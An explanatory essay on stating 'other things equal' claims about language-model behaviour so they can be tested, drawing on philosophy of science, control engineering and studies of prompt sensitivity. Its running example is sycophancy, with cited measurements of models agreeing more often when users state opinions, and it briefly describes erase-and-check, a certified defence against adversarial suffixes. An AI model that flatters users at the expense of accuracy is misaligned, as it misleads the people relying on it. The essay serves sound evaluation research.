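# "Other things equal" claims about AI behaviour and how to state them so that they can be tested

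## What an "other things equal" claim about a model says

An "other things equal" (ceteris paribus) claim is a claim that one factor changes an outcome, with a clause about all the other factors. For example, economists claim that a rise in demand raises prices, other things equal. Researchers make claims of the same form about the behaviour of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An invented example is that, other things equal, model M agrees more often with a user who states an opinion first.

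Suppose the user is deciding whether to rent or buy a flat. In one version the user writes "I think I should rent" and then asks for advice; in the other the user only asks. M agrees if its reply favours renting. Some replies will favour renting even when the user gives no opinion, so the claim is that a larger share of replies favour renting when the user gives that opinion first. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy.

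The nearest real measurement comes from Parikh (2026), *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, which asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from cat names to job offers. When the user announced a choice before asking ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), the models answered yes 24 percentage points more often on average than they did to the bare question, and 105 of the 106 shifted towards yes. That looks about as solid as findings on model behaviour get. But Parikh tested the models with no system prompt, in a single exchange, with replies restricted to yes or no, and each of those conditions is one of the "other things".

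### How much the clause has to cover

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a reply. In a finished product, the user writes only part of the prompt. The company that runs the product usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's text, and the prompt also includes the earlier turns of the conversation. The reply can also depend on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software either draws from those probabilities (sampling) or always takes the most likely candidate (greedy decoding). A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary.

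The model can also change. Vendors release new versions, and anyone with access to a model's internals can make a fine-tune, which is a model produced by training an existing one further on a smaller set of data. A deployment is a model used in a particular product, with that product's system prompt, tools and users. A context is one full setting in which a model runs: the wording, system prompt, conversation so far, tools and sampling settings.

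Wording alone can greatly change a model's answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models factual questions accompanied by a user's opinion in 21 different phrasings. When the user gave a wrong opinion as what "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is, accuracy fell by 0.29 from the bare question, to 0.28. The next most damaging phrasing, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 0.16. In Parikh's tests, two ways of expressing the user's preference shifted agreement in opposite directions. When "Luna is the better choice, right?" replaced the announced decision, average agreement dropped to 7.1 points below the bare question. For one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement was 48 points above its neutral rate with the announced decision and 28 points below it with the "right?" version.

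The effects of instructions are no more predictable. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing sycophancy, reports that the plain request "Do not be sycophantic" left some models unchanged and made others worse. Even the position of an instruction can matter. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied whether models gave up correct answers when the user objected. Moving the instruction on how to format the reply from the objection to the original question made one small model give way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same questions.

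The "other things" include what the model has stored about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and asked models for personal advice with and without that material. With a short profile of the user, overly agreeable replies rose 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change significantly in GPT 5.1. In a control experiment in *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' long-term memory, emptying the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models, though around 30% of replies still failed.

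The choice of sampling method can hide an effect. As Gupta and colleagues point out, if a model gives way in 20% of draws, its most likely reply is still to stand firm, so greedy decoding will show a rate of zero.

Some factors that seem likely to matter have little effect. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, varying the user's claimed expertise or authority changed accuracy by at most 0.02. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly reports that models agreed with users' mistaken beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and that whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. So the "other things equal" clause has to cover many factors, and intuition is a poor guide to which of them matter.

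### Notation

Let x stand for the factor of interest: x = 1 when the user states an opinion first, and x = 0 when the user does not. Let z stand for the listed factors, the conditions that the claim names, and u for the unlisted factors, all the conditions that it leaves out. Y(x, z, u) is then the rate of the behaviour under those conditions, here the share of M's replies that side with the opinion in question. The effect of stating an opinion first is

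Y(1, z, u) − Y(0, z, u).

Suppose the claim about M lists only two conditions, no system prompt and no earlier conversation. Suppose also that a researcher tests the claim and finds that M sides with the opinion in 60% of replies when the user states it and in 40% when the user does not, an effect of 20 percentage points. The researcher also had to use a particular wording, temperature and version of M, and these unlisted conditions make up the reference setting, u0.

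Changing u may or may not change the effect. If M has a stored profile of the user, both rates might rise by 15 points, to 75% and 55%. M then agrees more often, but the effect is still 20 points. If instead the researcher rewords the opinion and the rates come out at 35% and 40%, the effect is −5 points. The second case is an interaction, which means that the size or sign of one factor's effect depends on another factor.

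It is easy to confuse an effect with an interaction when reading results. Jain and colleagues found that overly agreeable replies become more common with user profiles, which leaves open whether a stated opinion would add more or less when the model also has a profile. Parikh's data contain an interaction. Adding "right?" lowered agreement in Claude Haiku 4.5 by 19 points when the neutral question was whether Luna is "the better choice", and by 51 points when it was whether to "go with" Luna.

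### Equal, or absent

The phrase "other things equal" has two readings. *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's names for them. On the comparative reading, the other factors must be the same in the two cases compared, whatever their values. For example, the volume of a gas grows in proportion to its temperature, other things equal, which means that the pressure may be high or low but must not change between the two measurements. For M, z and u must be the same on both sides of the minus sign. The system prompt can be anything, provided it is the same in both runs.

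The "other things equal" clause covers only factors that x does not influence. Adding an opinion to a prompt, for example, makes it longer, and nobody can keep the length fixed without changing something else. Even the factors the clause does cover can be hard to hold equal. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model's answer with objections made after it. At the two weakest levels of objection, only the early version named a rival answer, so timing and naming changed together. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model set-ups the researchers tested.

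On the exclusive reading, an "other things equal" claim applies only when disturbing factors are absent or stay within a harmless range. For example, the claim that planets move in ellipses, other things equal, requires forces other than the sun's pull to be negligible, not merely constant. The claim about M likewise applies only in contexts without anything that blocks or reverses the effect, such as a system prompt that tells M to challenge every opinion it encounters.

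Many claims need both readings. For example, the gas law compares two states of the same gas, and it holds only for gases that are close to ideal. Schurz proved that a comparative claim holds without restriction only where the causes do not interact, in a technical sense he defines. According to the encyclopedia, such cases are rare. Parikh's results with reworded questions suggest that language models will not be among them.

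An exclusive clause can be definite or indefinite. A definite clause names what it excludes, as in "A heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, provided that nobody is hammering on its end." For M, such a clause could be "provided that there is no system prompt, the conversation has just begun and the sampling temperature is 1.0." An indefinite clause excludes whatever might interfere without saying what that is. The stock example is "Birds can fly, other things equal." Even if someone rules out penguins, broken wings and oil slicks, a bird that meets every condition on the list may still fail to fly for some other reason. "M agrees more often with a user who states an opinion first, unless something in the context interferes" also has an indefinite clause, and most people probably mean this kind of claim when they write "other things equal" about a model.

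### False or empty

In *Provisoes*, Hempel (1988) asked, "What other things, and equal to what?" His example was a pair of bar magnets hanging side by side on threads. From the theory of magnetism, one would expect them to swing into line. A strong outside field or a draught would prevent this, and the theory does not rule out a draught. Each prediction therefore rests on a further assumption, which Hempel called a proviso, that the factors already taken into account are the only ones present that could affect the result.

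Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, turned this into a dilemma. The familiar statement of a law either describes a relation that does not always hold, which makes it false, or is shorthand for a statement that specifies no relation, which makes it empty. Lange credits the dilemma to Hempel but notes that Hempel never set it out in that form.

Read strictly, the claim about M is that the effect is positive for every u. A system prompt telling M to argue against whatever the user believes makes the effect negative, so the claim is false. Its author can exclude such prompts, but must then also exclude cases where the user ends the opinion with "right?". Lange's metal bar has the same problem: after excluding hammering, we must exclude a rigid casing that stops the bar from expanding, and the list has no obvious end. Exclusions also rule out too much. The law still holds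 when a tap only slides the bar along a smooth table. Similarly, a request not to be sycophantic doesn't change some models' behaviour, so ruling out all such requests would discard contexts in which the claim about M is true.

The alternative is to write only "unless something interferes". If the only sign of interference is that M failed to agree more often, no result can count against the claim. The opposite claim, that M agrees less often with such a user unless something interferes, would be equally impossible to refute. Lange's later *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* describes a runner who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things equal. When he fails on a good track and in good health, he says it was because the race fell on the third Sunday in March.

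A claim about how often M agrees allows for individual replies in which it does not, but not for a context in which the whole rate fails to rise. Hempel considered using probabilistic laws to solve this problem, but such a law would have to include how often disturbances occur, and the theory of magnetism contains no figures on the frequency of draughts. A test of M at u0 likewise contains no information on how many products use a system prompt that cancels the effect.

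Scientists are sometimes right to blame a failed prediction on a disturbance. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. But Hempel ruled out a general policy of blaming unspecified disturbances, which would leave a theory with no predictive force. Earman and Roberts concluded in 1999 that it is a mistake even to look for the conditions under which ceteris paribus laws are true.

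The dilemma arises when a claim about M is meant to hold in a context that nobody has tested, and people usually make claims about M for that purpose. It does not apply to "At u0 the effect was 20 points". That claim is neither false nor empty, and anyone who can recreate u0 can check it.

### Where the phrase comes from

Cicero used the words in their ordinary sense, and most of the early uses after him are in writing on economic questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that use to Petrus Olivi in 1295 and, in English, probably to William Petty's 1662 treatise on taxes. John Stuart Mill seldom wrote the phrase but did much to shape its meaning. As Hausman (2023) recounts in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, Mill held that political economists' claims are true "in the abstract" and fail in actual cases only because other causes disturb the result. He took as his example the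 science of tides, which has laws for the pull of the sun and moon but not for every coastline and sea floor. Alfred Marshall made the phrase standard among economists in 1890. He wrote that an economist studies a problem one bit at a time and shuts the inconvenient causes away "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus", a pound being an enclosure for stray animals. Marshall added that he was ignoring these causes for the time being, not supposing them to be inert. Philosophers took up the subject in earnest in the 1980s, while arguing over whether psychology and other sciences outside physics have laws at all.

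### Four ways to make the claim definite

A bounded-disturbance claim lists the disturbing factors, sets a range for each, and adds that unlisted factors have no effect. A purely comparative claim gives the difference a stated opinion makes when nothing else in the context changes. A population claim gives the average effect over a specified collection of contexts, such as users' conversations with M in a given month. A tendency claim, in the spirit of Mill, is that the stated opinion pushes M towards agreement even when something else outweighs it.

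## Listing the disturbances and assuming that nothing else matters

Suppose the company that runs model M wants to rely on the claim that M agrees more often with a user who states an opinion first. The company uses five system prompts, allows at most ten earlier exchanges in a conversation and sets the temperature at 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. A researcher puts these three conditions on a list. They are the listed factors z, and Z is the range of combinations that the company permits. The bounded-disturbance claim about M is then:

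for every z in Z, and for every u, Y(1, z, u) − Y(0, z, u) ≥ d.

If d is 12 percentage points, the claim is that stating the opinion first raises M's agreement by at least that much under any of the five system prompts and at any permitted length and temperature, whatever else is true of the context. The researcher claims nothing outside Z.

The researcher can try every z in Z, but only with the unlisted factors at some reference setting u0. At best, the tests will establish that the effect is at least 12 points throughout Z at u0. Extending the claim to every u requires a further assumption, usually that the unlisted factors have no effect.

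### The case for the form

A single context with z inside Z in which the effect is below 12 points would refute the bounded claim. Someone who had written "unless something interferes" could blame such a result on a user profile that M had stored. Here the profile is part of u and the claim covers every u, so blaming the profile means admitting that the claim was false. Stating the claim this way avoids the triviality in the falsity-or-triviality dilemma but risks falsity.

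Researchers can also search for a combination that refutes the claim. Five system prompts, eleven conversation lengths and three temperatures make 165 combinations. With two rates per combination and 1,000 replies for each rate, covering all of Z takes 330,000 short replies, which is large but feasible. The lowest of 165 noisy estimates will usually be lower than the true minimum, so researchers should repeat the worst combinations with fresh replies before rejecting the claim.

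The search is harder if Z includes free text, such as "any system prompt of up to 200 words", because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. A program can look for the prompt that lowers the effect most. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but if the program finds none, how strongly that supports the claim depends on how good the search method was. A list can also cover less than it seems to. The researcher listed the number of earlier exchanges but not their content, so whatever the user and M talked about in them belongs to u.

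### Three engineering precedents

Engineers rely on claims of this form. In robust control, they design controllers for machines whose exact behaviour they do not know. Consider a cruise control that corrects a car's speed. If v is the gap between actual and desired speed, a simple model is

dv/dt = −kv + w,

where k is the strength of the correction and w is the push from hills and wind. The engineer does not know w, only that it never exceeds 0.5 metres per second per second in either direction, which is about the pull of a one-in-twenty slope. Let k be 0.5 per second. Whenever the gap is larger than 1 metre per second, the correction is stronger than any permitted push, so the gap shrinks. Once the gap is within 1 metre per second it therefore stays there, for every possible sequence of hills and gusts. If the car's load can reduce k to 0.4, the limit becomes 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 metres per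 second.

The equation leaves things out, such as the delay between the throttle and the engine. Engineers can allow for this by treating everything the model omits as one unknown block and bounding how much the block can amplify a signal. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if that bound, multiplied by the amplification of the rest of the loop, is below one. Engineers typically get the bound by comparing the model's predictions with measurements on the real machine. So where the stakes are high, engineers using robust control assume that the effect of unlisted factors has a known limit, rather than that it is zero.

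Makers of automated vehicles handle the list differently. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the industry standard SAE J3016 in defining the domain as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and features that the road or traffic must have or lack. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives the example of a motorway system designed for a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. A slow shuttle might instead have predefined city routes with pedestrians and cyclists. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of the ISO standard on the subject, a vehicle at level 5, the highest level of automation, has an unlimited domain.

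In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions. It also asks them to show that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to the driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may have to narrow them. The company running M could likewise have its software check which system prompt is in use and count the exchanges, and stop relying on the 12 points when either falls outside Z. But in both cases, a monitor can only check conditions that somebody thought to list.

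The third precedent is the certificate of robustness for image classifiers. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give it a different label. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a certain size will do so. Suppose the highest-scoring label is 12 points ahead of the second, and a calculation from the network's weights shows that no score can change by more than 2 points per unit of distance between two images. The lead can then shrink by at most 4 points per unit, because the highest score can fall by 2 while the second rises by 2. The label therefore can't change at any distance below 3.

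Such a certificate requires no assumption about unlisted factors, because the image is the classifier's whole input. It covers noise, scratches, faint shadows and any other change to the image, as long as the total change is small enough. However, turning the picture by a few degrees can change many pixels by a lot, and the certificate does not cover changes that large.

Certificates for language models exist but cover narrow disturbances. Erase-and-check, for example, protects a filter for harmful requests against an attacker who adds tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a prompt, up to a set number. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to that number, and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker stayed within the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check catches the disguised request whenever the filter catches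 the original. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, and because it applies only to the filter's verdict, it doesn't limit how often a model like M agrees with anyone.

M does have a complete list of factors. If its weights and sampling settings are fixed, its replies depend only on the prompt, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The researcher could put the entire prompt into z, but then Z would contain every possible text, and there is no useful measure of distance between texts comparable to the distance between images. The added "right?" in Parikh's tests showed that one word can greatly change the rate of agreement. The researcher can test five system prompts and ten exchanges only because that list describes the prompt so incompletely, and everything it leaves out goes into u.

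### The same assumption in logic

Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into this problem when they tried to write common sense in logic. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding such conditions soon makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of more. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

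His remedy starts from the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. Taken by itself, he admitted, this seems to amount to "it can be used unless it can't", although it does at least suggest planning to use the boat. He then added a way of reasoning, circumscription, that lets a person or program conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Let P mean "is an obstacle" and let A(P) be the known facts about obstacles. Circumscription adds, for any description Φ,

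if A(Φ) holds and every Φ is a P, then every P is a Φ.

If some description Φ of the obstacles fits all the facts and covers nothing outside P, there are no obstacles beyond those it covers. When the facts do not require any obstacle to exist, Φ can be "nothing at all", so the boat is usable.

In another of McCarthy's examples, a program is to move one toy block onto another. The relevant statements it has found are that the move fails if either object is not a block, if something is on top of either, or if the one to be moved is too heavy. Circumscription lets it conclude that nothing else can prevent the move. As McCarthy points out, whether that is true depends on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements. Most of the applications in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) rest on the similar idea of assuming that things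 are abnormal in as few respects as possible.

The researcher gets from u0 to "every u" by assuming that no unlisted disturbance matters. This is reasonable if the researcher is ready to withdraw the conclusion. The conclusion of an ordinary logical proof still follows when premises are added, but a circumscribed conclusion may no longer follow once somebody mentions another disturbance, such as a leak.

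McCarthy illustrated the difference with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A listener who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, or objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat, has missed the point, because puzzles have a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common sense supply. If six such people were at a real river, a bystander would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis. A benchmark is like the puzzle because its author decides what goes into each prompt, while a product with real users is like the real river.

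The conclusion also depends on the vocabulary. McCarthy noted that the same facts about blocks, expressed with different predicates, can lead to different conjectures. Suppose one researcher lists "instructions about agreeing with the user" as a disturbance to M and another lists "instructions of any kind". If both then assume that nothing else matters, only the first has assumed that an instruction on how to format the reply is harmless. Gupta and colleagues' results with a moved formatting instruction suggest that the choice of wording matters.

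### Three assumptions that sound alike

"Nothing else matters" can mean at least three things. Suppose the researcher tested M without a stored user profile and left profiles off the list.

Under the no-effect assumption, a profile changes neither rate: Y(x, z, u) = Y(x, z, u0) for both values of x and every u. The 12-point difference then also applies to users with profiles. It would still apply under a slightly weaker assumption, that a profile may change both rates but only by the same amount. A single context in which an unlisted factor changes either rate is enough to refute the full no-effect assumption.

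The fixed-setting assumption is that u = u0. This limits the claim to M without a profile, so the effect with a profile could be 30 points or −30. The economist Lionel Robbins assumed something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that economic laws yield predictions only if other things remain unchanged. No experiment with a profile can count against a claim restricted in this way. But anyone who wants to use the claim must first check that their context matches u0, and few published results describe u0 fully enough for that.

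Under the small-effect assumption, a profile may change either rate, but by no more than e: |Y(x, z, u) − Y(x, z, u0)| ≤ e for both values of x. The bound e applies to the combined effect of all unlisted factors. Engineers make this kind of assumption about the unknown block in a control loop.

A researcher can easily switch from one of these to another without noticing. For example, a researcher might run every test without a profile, which justifies only a claim about u0, and then write in the summary that "M agrees more often with users who state an opinion first", which requires the no-effect assumption. When a colleague asks about profiles, the researcher replies that they surely make little difference, which is the small-effect assumption without a value for e.

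### How small the unlisted effects have to be

With a value for e, the researcher can work out how much of the effect is guaranteed in other settings. Suppose the effect at u0 is at least d. In another setting u, the rate with a stated opinion can have fallen by at most e, and the rate without one can have risen by at most e:

Y(1, z, u) ≥ Y(1, z, u0) − e

Y(0, z, u) ≤ Y(0, z, u0) + e.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

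Y(1, z, u) − Y(0, z, u) ≥ Y(1, z, u0) − Y(0, z, u0) − 2e ≥ d − 2e.

The factor of 2 arises because an effect is a difference between two rates, which can move in opposite directions so that their changes add up. The lead of the classifier's top class over the runner-up shrinks for the same reason.

Suppose M agrees in 52% of replies when the user states an opinion and in 40% when the user does not, so d is 12 points. If e is 4, the rates in another setting could be as close as 48% and 44%, which leaves an effect of at least 4 points. If e is 7, they could be 45% and 47%, an effect of −2 points. The researcher can guarantee that stating an opinion raises agreement only if e is less than 6, half of d.

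This is a worst case, because the full loss occurs only when a factor pushes the two rates in opposite directions, which is a form of interaction. A factor that raises both rates by 7 points leaves the effect at 12. A researcher who can bound the change in the effect directly should do so. If no unlisted factor changes the effect by more than 5 points, at least 7 of the 12 points remain, however far the two rates move together.

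Sampling error and small unlisted effects also weaken the guarantee. The 12 points are an estimate. With 1,000 replies for each rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so the true effect at u0 could be 7.7. With e at 4, subtracting 8 leaves −0.3, so the effect is no longer guaranteed to be positive. With 10,000 replies for each rate, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, and roughly 2.6 points remain after the same subtraction. Ten unlisted factors that can each move a rate by only 1 point could together move it by 10, which would allow an effect of −8.

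The hardest part is finding e. Engineers can bound the pull of a hill from the laws of mechanics, and they can calculate how sensitive a classifier is from its weights. M has no comparable theory, and nobody can measure the effect of unnamed factors. The researcher can only add some of them to the list, vary them and hope that the rest have no larger effect. The results so far do not suggest that e will be small. Parikh's two ways of expressing a preference produced average agreement rates 31 points apart.

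A larger e makes the claim less likely to be contradicted but also less informative. An effect of 3 points in a new setting contradicts the researcher's claim if e is 4, but not if e is 7, because the claim is then only that the effect is no worse than −2. The researcher has to fix e before the test. Otherwise they could choose a value that fits any result, and the claim would be no more testable than one qualified by "unless something interferes".

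### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the company runs M with one of its five system prompts and a stored profile, and finds an effect of 3 points where the researcher had claimed at least 12. The bounded-disturbance claim is then false. It rested on two beliefs, that the effect at u0 is at least 12 points and that unlisted factors have no effect, and at least one of them is false. The original 12 points may have been a fluke, or the effect may have been real and the profile cancelled most of it.

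*Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1970) makes this point with a story about a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Newton's theory survives each time because the observations contradict only the combination of the theory and the assumption that no other relevant cause is at work anywhere in the universe. The physicist can always keep the theory and replace that assumption.

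Hempel considered his argument stronger than the familiar one that a scientist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. He argued that even a complete set of theoretical principles does not imply any observation without a proviso. For example, Newton's laws yield the motions of the planets only if no electric, magnetic or frictional force is acting and no body outside the system is pulling on them.

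Each of Hempel's provisos covers a single application of a theory, but the bounded claim about M requires such an assumption for every context in Z at once. Someone can check one logged conversation for anything odd, but nobody can check all the future ones. An astronomer also knows that any disturbance has to be a force, while people who study M have no comparable theory of what sort of text counts as a disturbance.

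The measuring method may also be at fault. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) describes a hypothetical radio telescope whose readings conflict with a theory of gravity. Astronomers could reject either the theory of gravity or the theory of radio-optics behind the readings, because an experiment can show only that the theories involved are inconsistent. For M, the equivalent of the telescope is the person or program that judges whether a reply sides with the user. If this judge counts "renting could suit you, though buying has advantages" as agreement in one test and not in the other, the measured effect will fall even though M has not changed.

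The assumption that nothing else matters can itself be tested. Lakatos's method is to suppose that other factors are at work, name them, and test each one. If many of these suspicions prove wrong, the assumption gains some support. He still called accepting it a very risky decision, because doing so turns an anomaly into decisive evidence against the theory. Two anomalies in astronomy that looked much alike beforehand show the risk. The assumption was false for Uranus, but when Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, the fault was in Newton's theory, which physicists replaced with Einstein's.

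For language models, ruling out the obvious disturbances is only weak evidence that nothing else matters. Someone who had tested only the user's claimed expertise in Seo and colleagues' experiments could have concluded that details of presentation hardly matter, and would have missed the damage done by the phrasing with "we".

Rubin (2023), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a "Crisis" in Lakatos' Philosophy*, objects to researchers who treat the assumption that nothing else matters as beyond doubt while they test a theory. The assumption covers so many factors that it is unrealistic, and the same researchers often go on to study one of those factors. Rubin quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who asked why all the other psychologists were still busy if everything outside the theory under test had been worked out. The same question could be put to people who study prompts. Rubin accepts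 that scientists routinely use unrealistic models, and he doesn't object to making the assumption for a test, only to refusing to reconsider it when the result comes in.

The researcher can find out which belief was wrong by running M again at u0, whereas an astronomer cannot put a planet back where it was and remove its neighbours. If the effect at u0 is still 12 points, and the same method judged the replies in both tests, something unlisted reduced it in the company's setting. If the effect is 3 points at u0 as well, the original measurement was wrong and the profile may be correct. To narrow down the cause in the first case, the researcher can change the settings from u0 to the company's a few at a time, though this may miss two factors that matter only in combination. All of this requires a full record of u0, including the exact version of M, and a vendor that still offers that version.

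## Whether factors nobody lists change the result

If unlisted factors have no effect, the rate of a behaviour will stay the same when someone changes a comma, replaces a word with a synonym or runs the model on different chips. Researchers have tried all three, but most measured how many test questions a model answers correctly rather than how often it agrees with a user, so their figures apply to M only by analogy.

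### One character between examples

Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the question, with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the question mark, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.3 percentage points higher with its best separator than with its worst. The gap was 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of common sense, the larger Llama-3.1-70B had a wider gap than the 8B version, at 40 points against 29.1. GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, answering 78.6% of questions correctly when "@" separated the examples and 33.0% when "?" did.

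The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators is a harsh measure. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Someone who picks a separator without thinking will usually get a score near the average. But the bounded-disturbance claim about M covers every u, including a prompt with question marks between its examples. Sclar and colleagues had already reported formatting effects of up to 76 points in 2023, in the models of that time.

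### Why a change without meaning can matter

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Each layer revises them, and the last layer's numbers determine the probability of each possible next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat this process as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change between two prompts with the same meaning.

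Let h0 and h1 be the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and let p(h) be the probability of a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion around h0 approximates the function by a straight line:

log p(h1) − log p(h0) ≈ g · (h1 − h0).

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which log p changes with each number in h0. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so to the same approximation

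|log p(h1) − log p(h0)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h1 − h0‖.

If the model placed prompts with the same meaning close together, the right-hand side of the bound would be small and the two probabilities would have to be nearly equal. Image classifiers do something like this. In ResNet, for example, pictures of the same class move closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu found the opposite in language models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between differently worded versions of the same question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from growing.

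If the gradient has length 0.01 (an invented figure) and the distance is 70, such a bound allows the log probability to change by up to 0.7, which changes the probability by a factor of about two. A token with a probability of 30% under one wording could then have anything from about 15% to 60% under the other.

The bound allows a large change but does not imply one. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the probability hardly changes, however far apart the states are. A straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may not be short. Liu and Chu do have some direct evidence, because sensitivity to wording fell when they forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer. Their 11 models each had at most 4 billion parameters, so the analysis may not describe the far larger models used in commercial products.

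In one of the models, typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and synonyms moved them least. A typing error splits a word into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. In all but two of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the raw scores for the next token than the question itself did.

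### Differences between machines

Even with sampling off and the same prompt, rounding can change M's reply. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests the server processes together).

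Such a difference matters when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two replies then continued from different words.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with sampling off, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, was 9.15 points for one model and 4.60 for another, both of which write out long reasoning before they answer. It was below 2 points for the two models that do not. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6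 points for all four models. Switching to the more precise 32-bit format nearly removed the variation.

The 9 points are less alarming than they look, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. The percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so the figure is about what one would see if the result on every problem were decided by a new coin toss after each change of hardware. Using more problems reduces this randomness, which fits the much smaller figures on MATH500. A rate that the researcher estimates from thousands of M's replies would probably vary even less, unless a particular set-up favours one kind of answer.

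The batch size on a commercial service can change with the number of other customers, and a researcher who only sends prompts can neither see nor set it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) recounts that in 2025 He and the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in outputs on such services to batch size. Their software makes a chip produce the same output at any batch size, but it makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. Outputs can still differ between types of chip. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by ten points or more between repeated runs at temperature 0, so a single run at that setting is not enough to establish the rate of a behaviour.

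### When the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in how they worded the instructions, labelled the options (with letters or numbers) and requested the answer.

A common way to score a multiple-choice question is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. A model that would have answered correctly in its own words can fail this test because its reply would have begun differently. Hua and colleagues compared this method with one in which another model checks the full reply against the correct answer.

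The scoring method made a great difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can be at most about 2.5 points apart, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. On mathematics problems, conventional scoring with a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those of the model judge.

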